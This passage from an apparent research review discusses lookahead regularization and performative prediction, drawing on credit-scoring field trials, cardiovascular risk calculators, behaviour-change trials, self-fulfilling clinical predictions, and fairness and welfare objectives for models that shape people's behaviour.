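Improvement-focused recourse continued to work even in the three non-linear datasets, which the theory did not cover. Losses under the other recourse methods were usually severe, although they were small when relationships were non-linear and noise was multiplicative. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, and they again gave their methods correct causal knowledge. They also used no data from lenders. The results therefore show what can happen when gaming is easy, but not how often lenders' advice fails.

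SCHUFA had to respond to a milder change of this kind. In its older scores, every credit card inquiry through a comparison website counted against the consumer. As more people used these sites and shopped online, SCHUFA changed how it counted inquiries, and their weight fell from 40% in the existing bank score to about 20% in the new one. People's behaviour had changed what SCHUFA needed to measure, even though they were not necessarily trying to influence their scores.

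### Whether borrowers act on their scores

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) provides the best field evidence. FICO scores are widely used in US lending. In 2015 the student lender Sallie Mae began showing borrowers their scores on its website, with two reasons for each score. The researchers randomly assigned about 90% of more than 400,000 borrowers to receive quarterly emails about this feature. The others could see their scores but received no emails.

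By the end of the first year, 21.4% of the people who received emails had viewed their scores, about 8 percentage points more than would have without the emails. The share of recipients with a payment at least 30 days late was 0.7 percentage points lower than the control group's 17.5%. Recipients' average FICO score was 0.7 points higher than the control group's 676.

These averages include many people who never opened an email. Among those who viewed their scores because of an email, viewing reduced the chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points and raised the score by 8.2 points, assuming the emails worked only by leading people to view their scores. The effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant after two years, while the effect on scores remained fairly steady.

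People who began with scores between 600 and 638 responded most. Their late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 in the rest of the population. People who began with scores below 600 responded less, perhaps because many were already at least 90 days behind and had deeper financial problems.

This was a real improvement, since paying on time is part of what a lender tries to predict. But it does not show that people follow a model's weights, which is the assumption behind the gradient step. Among the 3,511 borrowers who completed a survey, those who had received emails were less likely to overestimate their scores, but no better at identifying actions that would improve their creditworthiness. They may have taken more care to pay their bills because they learned that their credit was worse than they thought.

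Other messages have had larger or less consistent effects. Liao, Martin, Wang and colleagues, in *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, found that warnings about credit reporting reduced default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points. In *Nudging credit scores in the field*, text reminders improved payment patterns among people with middling scores but did not raise their scores. The reminders lowered the scores of people who started with high scores, because more of their debts went to collection.

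A product designed to raise credit scores can also leave people worse off. Credit-builder loans let borrowers establish a record of regular repayment. *Credit building or credit crumbling?* (2022) randomly encouraged some people to take one out and found no average effect on their scores. The loans raised scores among people without existing loans but lowered them among people who already had loans, because this second group fell behind on the older debts. A lender that recommended the product to every rejected applicant would help some build a credit history and push others into arrears.

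## Medical risk prediction and lifestyle change

Heart-risk calculators suit lookahead regularization better than credit scores do. Researchers have also studied them more closely, following millions of patients after a first assessment and running dozens of trials on whether people who learn their risk change how they live.

### What a risk calculator estimates

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's recorded features to estimate the chance of a medical outcome. British doctors use one called QRISK to estimate a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. National guidelines suggest considering a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, if the estimate is above 10%. An estimate of 12% means that about 12 in 100 past patients with the same features had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, under whatever care they received.

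Some of those patients started treatment after their features were recorded, which researchers call treatment drop-in. Suppose a group's untreated risk is 20%, a drug cuts it by a quarter, and half the group starts taking the drug straight after the assessment. The records will show a risk of 17.5%. A doctor who takes 17.5% as the untreated risk will underestimate it, and if she then subtracts a quarter for the drug, she will put the treated risk at 13.1% when it is actually 15%.

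People often change one answer in a risk calculator to see how a new habit would affect their risk. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, warn that this will "rarely, if ever" give the correct risk. Changing "smoker" to "ex-smoker" gives the risk of people who had already quit, who may differ from current smokers in unrecorded ways. When someone enters a lower weight, the calculator leaves their blood pressure unchanged, although losing weight would probably lower it, so the result omits part of the benefit.

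A visitor who does this wants a prediction under intervention, an estimate of what her risk would be if she took a particular action. The review found only 13 papers in health research, up to the end of 2019, that described methods for making such predictions.

### One patient, several answers

In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built several models of ten-year cardiovascular risk from the records of 4 million British patients. They applied each model to Jane, an imaginary 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes, a body mass index (BMI) of 30, high cholesterol and a systolic blood pressure of 140. The ordinary predictive model puts her risk at 15.32% if she does not take blood-pressure drugs and 17.68% if she does. If Jane took these figures as advice, she would avoid a treatment that works. A likely reason for the higher figure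 is that doctors prescribe the drugs to people whose blood pressure has been worse than a single reading shows.

One remedy is to fix the drugs' coefficient at the effect found in randomized trials. Jane's risk is then 17.25% without the drugs and 12.79% with them. But if she takes them and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the same model gives 11.05%, because the benefit is counted twice, once for the drugs and once for the lower reading. Sperrin and colleagues correct this by using her pre-treatment blood pressure at both visits, which gives 17.54% without the drugs and 13.01% with them each time.

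The model has two parts so that it can handle several possible actions. The first is an ordinary predictive model, which estimates Jane's current risk at 16.88%. The second adjusts that estimate for any change she makes, using effects from published reviews. Each extra point of blood pressure multiplies the rate of disease by 1.025, each unit of BMI by 1.022, and each extra mmol/L of harmful cholesterol by 1.214. Lowering her blood pressure to 120 would reduce Jane's risk to 10.74%, and taking statins would reduce it to 12.64%.

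Sperrin and colleagues report that a diet that lowers her BMI by five would reduce her risk to 15.20%, and say that this figure includes the resulting falls in cholesterol and blood pressure. This appears to be a mistake, because 15.20% matches the effect of the weight loss alone. Their multipliers give about 12.8% when the other two changes are included. Leaving those changes out would hide more than half of the diet's benefit.

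A two-part calculator would suit people who treat predictions as advice, because anyone who changed an answer would see the causal component's estimate. It would also avoid much of the loss of accuracy that comes from using one function both to predict current risk and to estimate the effects of changes. When Sperrin and colleagues put causal effects into a single model, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the two-part version. The calculator would need a way to distinguish answers that describe the user now from hypothetical ones.

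The causal component depends on evidence from outside the records. When the researchers tried to estimate treatment effects from the records, some came out reversed, which they attribute to confounding. More powerful prediction does not solve this problem. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of models that forecast the course of a disease, warns that these models can forecast very well under the care patients actually received and still fail to predict what would happen under a different treatment.

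Non-causal models still have uses. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to a claim that such models may be futile or harmful, arguing that their purpose is to predict an outcome, not to show what would change it. A clinic deciding whom to invite first for a check-up may need only that prediction.

### The PREDICT-CVD study

PREDICT is a system that New Zealand doctors use to assess cardiovascular risk, and it enrols their patients in a long-running study. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, used its records on 453,451 people to compare three ways of estimating five-year risk after a change:

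1. **Altering the inputs.** They changed the relevant entry in the ordinary model, for example from "current smoker" to "ex-smoker", and kept everything else the same.
2. **Weighting the records.** They compared people who had made the change by a follow-up visit within two years with people who had not. Each person's weight depended on how likely someone with their recorded characteristics was to make the change, so that the two groups became similar on those characteristics.
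3. **Borrowing published effects.** They took the effect of each change from earlier reviews of the evidence.

The second and third methods both multiply a person's ordinary prediction by a relative risk, which is the risk with the change divided by the risk without it. The table gives the median risk among the people each change would apply to:

| Change | Risk now | Altered inputs | Weighted records | Published effects |
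|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoking | 3.89% | 2.46% | 2.73% | 2.84% |
| Lower blood pressure without drugs | 4.88% | 3.68% | 4.54% | 3.18% |
| Start blood-pressure drugs | 3.91% | 3.93% | 4.53% | 2.85% |
| Lower cholesterol without drugs | 3.06% | 2.24% | 2.78% | 2.29% |
| Start cholesterol-lowering drugs | 2.79% | 1.99% | 2.85% | 2.09% |

All three methods show a benefit from giving up smoking. Altering the ordinary model's inputs suggests that about 14 in 1,000 typical smokers would avoid a cardiovascular event over five years by quitting, while the published effect suggests 10 or 11. A smoker who relied on the ordinary model would be rightly advised to quit but would overestimate the benefit.

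One causal method gives an estimate that lowering blood pressure without drugs reduces risk by 0.34 percentage points, while the other gives 1.70, five times as much. These two estimates differ more from each other than either does from the estimate obtained by altering the inputs. Someone deciding whether to work on her blood pressure or her cholesterol could therefore get a different answer depending on which causal method is used.

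The results for blood-pressure drugs are worse. Both methods that rely on the New Zealand records estimate that starting the drugs raises risk on average, even though the altered inputs include a fall in blood pressure to 130. Changing only the medication entry gives a relative risk of 1.41. Lin and colleagues call an increase implausible and almost certainly a result of confounding that their adjustments didn't remove.

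They don't assume the published effects are correct either, because trial results may not carry over to ordinary patients. The "risk now" column also includes the benefit of treatments people started later. They recommend trying several methods and reporting the whole range of results.

### What this means for a lookahead penalty

In lookahead training, the interval model g learns from the same kind of records. For the drugs, it could easily get the direction of their effect wrong. Training would then penalize a predictive model that encouraged people to start treatment and push it towards discouraging them.

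Another problem is that requiring confidence can favour the estimate with the weaker causal basis. For stopping smoking, altering the inputs gives a relative risk of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.70), while weighting the records gives 0.70 (0.20 to 1.20). If g used the second interval, it would penalize a model for encouraging people to stop smoking, because the interval does not rule out harm. The first interval would incur no such penalty, but it is narrow only because altering the inputs assumes that the difference between smokers and ex-smokers is causal.

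The published estimate for stopping smoking is meant to describe a causal effect, and its interval is fairly narrow, from 0.62 to 0.85. For well-studied habits, a designer could take g's lower bounds from evidence like this. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test this approach in their diabetes experiment.

### Whether people change their habits

Three reviews cover most of the trials on whether personal risk estimates change behaviour. *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?* (French, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) covers nine earlier reviews containing 36 studies. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combines 18 studies of risk estimates from DNA tests. *Effect of interventions incorporating personalised cancer risk information on intentions and behaviour* (Usher-Smith,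 Silarova and colleagues, 2018) covers 19 trials of cancer risk estimates.

| Information given | Behaviour | Effect (95% interval) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-based risk | Stopping smoking | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.63 to 1.35) | Hollands and colleagues |
| DNA-based risk | Healthier diet | 0.12 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.24) | Hollands and colleagues |
| DNA-based risk | Physical activity | −0.03 standard deviations (−0.13 to 0.08) | Hollands and colleagues |
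| Cancer risk | Attending screening | Relative risk 1.00 (0.97 to 1.03) | Usher-Smith and colleagues |
| Medical images | Stopping smoking | Odds ratio 2.81 (1.23 to 6.41) | French and colleagues |
| "Lung age" from a breathing test | Stopping smoking | Relative risk 2.12 (1.24 to 3.62) | French and colleagues |

A ratio of 1, or a difference of 0 standard deviations, means no effect. The result for images comes from only three trials, and another review that French and colleagues include found a significant effect on smoking in only one of seven studies. None of the nine reviews concluded that risk information had strong or consistent effects. Numerical estimates, which most online calculators provide, were among the least promising. In one review, three trials with 2,784 people found no significant effect of heart-risk estimates on smoking, diet, exercise or drinking.

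These trials mostly tested whether a risk estimate motivates people, not whether people respond by changing the inputs that the model weights most heavily. A genetic result gives people a reason to act but doesn't show them what to do, because they can't change their DNA. Similarly, all eight breast cancer trials in the review by Usher-Smith and colleagues used a model based on age, family history and other factors that women can do little to change. The review found no trials that measured diet, exercise or drinking.

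French and colleagues found that only one of the 36 studies tried to convince people that changing their behaviour would reduce their risk. They cite research on general health warnings, in which messages that made people feel more at risk changed behaviour by 0.23 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.45 when the messages also increased people's belief that a change would work and that they could manage it. A calculator that shows how much each change would help might therefore change behaviour more than a risk estimate alone.

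One trial in the cancer review nearly tested this. People at British stop-smoking services received estimates of their lung cancer risk if they smoked and if they stopped. The estimates had no detectable effect on quitting among 297 current smokers, but among 216 people who had recently quit, they multiplied the odds of staying off cigarettes by 1.91 (interval 1.03 to 3.55).

#### Newer trials

The newest large trial again favours images, but the effect is small. Wennstig, Själander and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of pictorial-based information about atherosclerosis on adherence to lifestyle recommendations*, report on 3,532 Swedes who had ultrasound scans of their neck arteries. Half received colour-coded pictures of their results, followed by a call from a nurse. After three years, 40.7% of this group had improved on a lifestyle score that ran from 4 to 12, compared with 35.8% of the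 control group. The average score rose by 0.25 points in the picture group and 0.09 in the control group. Participants reported their own habits and knew which group they were in, and only 1,817 had complete data. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the pictures from that of the call.

Other recent results are weaker. *Coronary atherosclerosis screening in asymptomatic adults using coronary artery calcium*, a 2025 review of heart scans, found five trials that measured behaviour. Only one reported a significant difference in a lifestyle habit, daily exercise. In *From Misperception to Prevention*, a 2026 study of 200 Hungarians who all received written estimates of their risk, the share with an accurate idea of it rose from 39.0% to 50.5% in a year. Extra individual or group sessions made no significant difference to their health.

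Even a full programme of advice may not prevent disease. *Using clinical prediction models to personalise lifestyle interventions for cardiovascular disease prevention* (Bruninx, Scheenstra and colleagues, 2021) reviews 32 programmes that used a risk model to guide lifestyle advice. The largest, a Danish trial with 59,616 people, offered risk assessments and counselling, and found no significant difference in heart disease after ten years.

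### When most people do nothing

Under the gradient step, everyone changes, but in the New Zealand records, only 11% of smokers who came back within two years of their assessment had quit. Average systolic blood pressure among returning patients fell by 1.06 points. There was no comparison group, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

A designer who saw such figures might reduce the step size η until the predicted average matched them, but the penalty could then check the wrong actions. An average fall of one point could mean that one person in ten lowered their blood pressure by ten points and the others did nothing. With the smaller η, training would check whether a one-point fall was safe for everybody, and the data would contain plenty of similar people. It would never check the ten-point fall, the only action anyone took. For smoking, an 11% step is meaningless because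 a person either quits or doesn't.

If one person in ten acts, it is better to keep η at the size of a real change and multiply the penalty by a tenth. In the earlier two-model example, training selected the safer but slightly less accurate model when λ was above 0.025. When one person in ten acts, the other model's average penalty falls from 0.08 to 0.008, so λ must be above 0.25 for training to select the safer model. People who do nothing add roughly the same amount under either model, so they hardly affect the choice. The threshold is higher because the safer model gives everyone slightly worse predictions but benefits only the few who act.

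If everyone is equally likely to act, this adjustment is the same as dividing λ by ten. The adjustment is harder if some groups respond more than others, as borrowers with middling credit scores did in the Sallie Mae experiment. The designer then needs to know who is likely to act, and most of the health trials are too small to show this reliably.

### When clinicians act on the prediction

Doctors may respond to a risk estimate more than patients do, because guidelines often tie a treatment to a risk threshold. In the Swedish trial, participants' doctors also received the pictures, and earlier reports from the trial found that prescriptions of cholesterol-lowering drugs increased.

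van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this kind of response can harm patients while the model appears to work well. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It trains a model on past records, which correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

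Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones:

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 50% | 30% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

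The AUC, much like the C-statistic, measures how well the model ranks patients, with tied pairs counting as half. It rises because using the model has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though ten more patients in every hundred now die within six months.

A model that improves outcomes can score worse once doctors act on it. Suppose that without statins, half the population has a 20% risk of a heart attack and the other half has a 10% risk. If doctors use a model to give statins to the first group and its risk falls to 15%, the model's AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this drop would end a policy that was preventing heart attacks.

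Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, is no better as a test of benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then its use either didn't change treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 30% survive. Retraining would correct the prediction to 30% and make the case for withholding treatment look stronger.

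Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The same mechanism could operate in other settings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that rules out an artificial lung for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

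Lookahead regularization, as Rosenfeld and colleagues describe it, would miss the harm in the radiotherapy example. The tumour's growth rate stays the same, so x′ equals x, and the prediction affects survival only through the doctor's decision, which is a case of outcome performativity. A designer could model the hospital's treatment rule instead of the patient's response, and the rule is easier to predict than a patient's habits. But the penalty would then require an estimate of survival without radiotherapy, and the hospital has no records of untreated patients.

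Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to test a model with a trial that randomly chooses which clinicians can see it, then compares the outcomes of all their patients. Detecting a fall in survival from 60% to 50% would take roughly 400 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

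## Who benefits and who bears the cost

Lookahead training can leave some people worse off even if the designer correctly predicts how people will respond and what will result. Its objective treats any rise in the outcome y as an improvement, regardless of what the person gave up for it, and takes the designer's choice of y as given.

### What an action takes from the person

A patient who raises her health score by exercising gives up time and perhaps money, and the lookahead penalty ignores both. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention such sacrifices only in a footnote, where they say that a designer could limit people's actions to a budget. A budget would rule out the most demanding actions, but the remaining ones might still not be worth the time or money they take.

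The gradient step makes the problem easy to calculate, because it is the best response of someone for whom changing a feature by d costs d²/(2η). Suppose an extra hour of weekly exercise really adds 1 point to a person's health score, η is 0.5, and she values a real point as much as a predicted one. Her result depends on the coefficient that the model gives to exercise:

| Published coefficient | Extra hours | Gain in y | Cost of effort | Net result |
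|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

The coefficient of 3 improves y the most but leaves her worse off. She does best when the coefficient equals the true effect, and she loses whenever it is more than twice the true effect. Lookahead training can push towards exaggerated coefficients because a higher y′ lowers the penalty. In the wine and diabetes tests, it improved outcomes partly by enlarging coefficients.

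A designer could leave people to weigh the costs themselves, since they know their own costs better and nobody has to follow the model. That works if the coefficient is accurate, because a person can stop adding exercise when more isn't worth it to her. If training has inflated the coefficient, she is weighing her effort against a gain she won't get. A designer could instead require the gain to be at least as large as the cost, by changing the penalty from max(0, y − ℓ′) to max(0, y + c(x, x′) − ℓ′). The designer would then need an estimate of each person's costs in the same units as the outcome.

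### The people an improvement rate leaves out

Suppose one model leads nine people in ten to gain 1 point and the tenth to lose 5, while another leads everyone to gain 0.3. The first model has an improvement rate of 90% and the higher average gain, 0.4 against 0.3. A designer who wanted at least 90% of people to improve would accept it, even though one person in ten is worse off.

Lookahead training penalizes large shortfalls more than small ones, but it penalizes a given loss equally whoever suffers it, and the people who lose may have something in common. A linear model implies the same advice for everyone, so one that predicts better outcomes at lower body weight could help most patients and harm those who are already underweight. Reporting the average loss among people who end up worse off, and the improvement rate for each group, would reveal such harm.

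### Unequal costs of responding

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define a decision rule's social burden as the average cost that people with good outcomes, whom the rule should accept, would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they choose to. They study responses that don't change outcomes, and assume that a profile with a better chance of a good outcome always costs more to reach. Under these assumptions, the social burden rises when a designer makes the rule more accurate by allowing for people's responses.

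In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, the lender cut its errors from 29% to 25% by raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. This also increased the social burden from 0.21 to 0.57 times the value of acceptance. If another group has the same scores but needs twice as much effort to raise them, its burden is twice as large, so the gap between the groups also grows from 0.21 to 0.57.

Groups can bear different burdens even when they find it equally hard to respond to a model. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the score required for a loan therefore widens the gap in burden between the two groups.

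*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) shows that when raising a score is harder for one group than another, the classifier also makes different errors for each group. Suppose a lender's applicants are qualified if they start with a score of 0.5 or more, and that group A can raise its scores by up to 0.3 and group B by up to 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 would sort group A perfectly, and 0.6 would do so for group B. If the lender uses 0.7 for both, it accepts unqualified members of A who started between 0.4 and 0.5 and rejects qualified members of B who started between 0.5 and 0.6.

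Hu and colleagues also find that a subsidy for the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off. In this example, a lender that considers wrongful rejections the worse mistake would choose a threshold of 0.6. If a subsidy halves group B's costs, its members can afford to raise their scores by 0.2, and the lender's best threshold becomes 0.7. The lender still accepts the same members of B, but one who started at 0.6 now has to spend half of what acceptance is worth, instead of nothing. Members of A who started between 0.3 and 0.4 lose their loans, and only the lender gains, because it makes fewer mistakes.

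These results concern gaming, but real improvement is also harder for some people than for others. Lookahead training with a single step size assumes that everyone can take the action. People who can't may get less accurate predictions without any of the benefit.

#### Fairness when behaviour changes

Two common fairness criteria conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. Error-rate balance requires a rule to accept the same share of qualified people in each group, and the same share of unqualified people. Predictive parity requires accepted people to be equally likely to be qualified in each group. Suppose a lender meets the first criterion by accepting 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. If 50% of one group and 16% of the other would repay, the lender violates predictive parity, because 80% of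 accepted applicants repay in the first group but only 43% in the second.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, let the base rates respond to the rule. In their model, a person complies (by paying tax, for example) if the cost to her is at most

r × (share of compliers accepted − share of non-compliers accepted)

where r, the stakes, is what a favourable decision is worth to her. An institution can therefore equalize error rates first and then adjust the stakes until both groups comply at the same rate, which satisfies both criteria. Three examples show what this can involve:

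| Cost of complying, group X | Cost of complying, group Y | Stakes | Compliance in X | Compliance in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, spread 1 | Mean 1, spread 1 | Higher for Y | 50% → 50% | 16% → 50% |
| Mean 0, spread 2 | Mean 1, spread 1 | Equal | 50% → 84% | 16% → 84% |
| Mean 0, spread 2 | Mean −1, spread 1 | Equal, but penalizing compliance | 50% → 16% | 84% → 16% |

The second example satisfies both criteria, treats the groups alike and raises compliance. The first requires the same decision to bring larger rewards for group Y, and the third makes the groups equal because almost everyone stops complying. Penn and Patty don't recommend unequal stakes, which would mean treating people differently because of their group. Their model applies when people can choose their behaviour in anticipation of a decision, so it could fit some loan applicants but not medical diagnoses.

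### Does a steering model mislead people?

Lookahead training reversed the signs of some coefficients in the wine test. If it did the same to a health model, a doctor or journalist who read the coefficients as a summary of the data would be misled. A visitor who only wanted to know her present risk would get a less accurate answer so that other visitors would act better. If people learned that the publisher had adjusted the model to influence them, they might stop trusting it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, cite Khosrowi's similar concern that letting values shape a predictive model may undermine its credibility. Khosrowi also warns that trying to counteract every effect of predictions on behaviour could mean giving up real benefits.

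The case for steering is that a model trained only for accuracy misleads people in ways that can harm them. If a publisher can foresee that patients will read a coefficient on alcohol as advice, the coefficient's accuracy about past patients is a weak defence. There may also be no single plainest description of the data. For example, the two models of exercise and wine fitted almost equally well but implied opposite advice.

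This defence is convincing when the models are almost equally accurate, because choosing between them for their advice then hides little that the data could establish. It is much less convincing when the designer gives up a lot of accuracy, as on the invented curve with the largest step size, because the designer then knows of a much better description and publishes a worse one. The publisher should at least tell users that it trained the model to influence their behaviour, and how much accuracy was lost as a result. A two-part calculator like the one for heart risk would avoid much of this conflict.

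### Whose outcome counts

The organisation that publishes a model decides what the outcome y measures. If a lender chooses repayment, y improves when a borrower skips meals to make her payments. If an insurer chooses lower claims, y also improves when a customer pays for repairs that her policy covers.

The organisation's interests often overlap with the person's. A loan default, for example, harms the borrower as well as the lender. Every predictive model needs an outcome to predict, and models trained only for accuracy use the same outcomes as those trained with lookahead. But lookahead training also shapes people's behaviour to raise that outcome.

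How much this matters depends on how far the organisation can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as

the maximum, over the models f it could publish, of the average distance between people's current data and their data under f

A firm with a lot of performative power can steer people towards more predictable or profitable behaviour, but one with little can do hardly any better than train on past data.

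Hardt and colleagues prove that a monopoly's power is limited by how much better its service is than people's other options. Suppose a loan is worth €1,000 to an applicant, her next-best option is worth €600, and raising her score costs €50 a point. She will spend at most the €400 difference, so no rule can get her to raise her score by more than 8 points. In a simple model with two lenders offering equally good loans, competition reduces each lender's power to zero, because if either demanded more effort than necessary, applicants would go to the other.

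Performative power measures how much people change in response to a model, but not whether the change benefits them. Lookahead training can help people only if they respond to the model, and the model's publisher could exploit that same responsiveness for its own ends.

It could also publish one model and decide with another. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, prove that an institution free to do this can always predict at least as accurately as with a single model. One of their examples uses the same formulas as the earlier loan example with two groups, where the best single model had an average squared error of 0.183. Suppose the lender instead publishes a 0% chance of repayment for the weaker group and 100% for the stronger one, and that applicants respond to these published figures. The weaker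 group's true chance falls from 23% to 20%. The lender privately uses the correct figures, and its error falls to 0.16. (The paper's own solution is more extreme, and would mean publishing chances of −50% and 150%.)

An institution may refrain from deceiving people because they could notice the difference between the model it publishes and the one it uses, and leave. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues represent this as a penalty on the distance between the two models. The penalty limits what the institution can gain by deception but may not remove the incentive, and people who need credit or insurance often can't leave easily. The researchers therefore call for regulation. A lender using lookahead training would have the same incentive, since it could publish the model that gives good advice and use a more accurate one for its decisions.

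### Welfare as the training objective

Nir Rosenfeld, the first author of the lookahead paper, has since argued for a broader objective. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, propose training models to maximize social welfare:

average of w(x) × u(x, y; π)

π is the policy that follows from the model's predictions, u is how much a person benefits under that policy, and w is the weight a social planner, such as a government, gives to people with her features. Choosing to maximize accuracy is also a value judgement, because accuracy is a special case in which everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction and has the same weight.

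Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they get extra help. Even if the model is accurate, some of the students it selects may turn down the help, and others may gain little from passing. A welfare objective can account for both.

An objective that adds up each person's benefit u, multiplied by a weight, could address several objections to lookahead training. The benefit u can subtract the effort an action takes, and it can measure the borrower's good instead of the lender's. The weights can protect people who would otherwise lose badly. In the earlier example, equal weights favour the model that gives nine people 1 point and takes 5 from the tenth over the model that gives everyone 0.3. Doubling the tenth person's weight reverses the choice, because the weighted totals become −1 and 3.3.

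Somebody has to choose the weights and compare benefits between people, and Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that critics of welfare economics have long objected to both. They also recognize that many companies will pursue profit instead, so they want training methods that let a planner balance a company's goals against social benefit.

#### Allocating accuracy

*Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) applies the idea to the narrower question of who should get correct predictions when a model can't be right about everyone. The aim is to favour the people who would benefit most, but if a designer asks people how much they would benefit, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. The paper instead proposes an auction among the people in the training data. Each person bids for a correct prediction, and the bids become weights in training. Anyone who gets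 a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would have secured it.

Suppose a classifier can be right either about one person who values a correct prediction at 5, or about three others who value it at 1 each. Training only for accuracy favours the three, even though being right about the one person produces more total welfare. If people bid for correct predictions and she pays the sum of the bids she outweighs, she pays 3 whether she bids 5 or 10, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

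For a broad class of linear models, Sadi and colleagues prove that expected total payments stay below a fixed limit however large the dataset is. They tested this on census data, using simulated values instead of bids from real people, and at most 20 people paid. Welfare rose by up to 5% when the simulated values depended on people's working hours. When the values depended on the outcome being predicted, welfare rose by up to 23%, but accuracy fell by up to 21%.

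Whenever lookahead training gives up accuracy, it raises the question of whose predictions should become worse, which its objective doesn't consider. An auction would be a troubling way to decide this for loans or health care. Sadi and colleagues warn that some people couldn't afford to bid what a correct prediction is worth to them, and that a few people would pay for a model that benefits everyone else. They suggest that the organisation could subsidize the payments.
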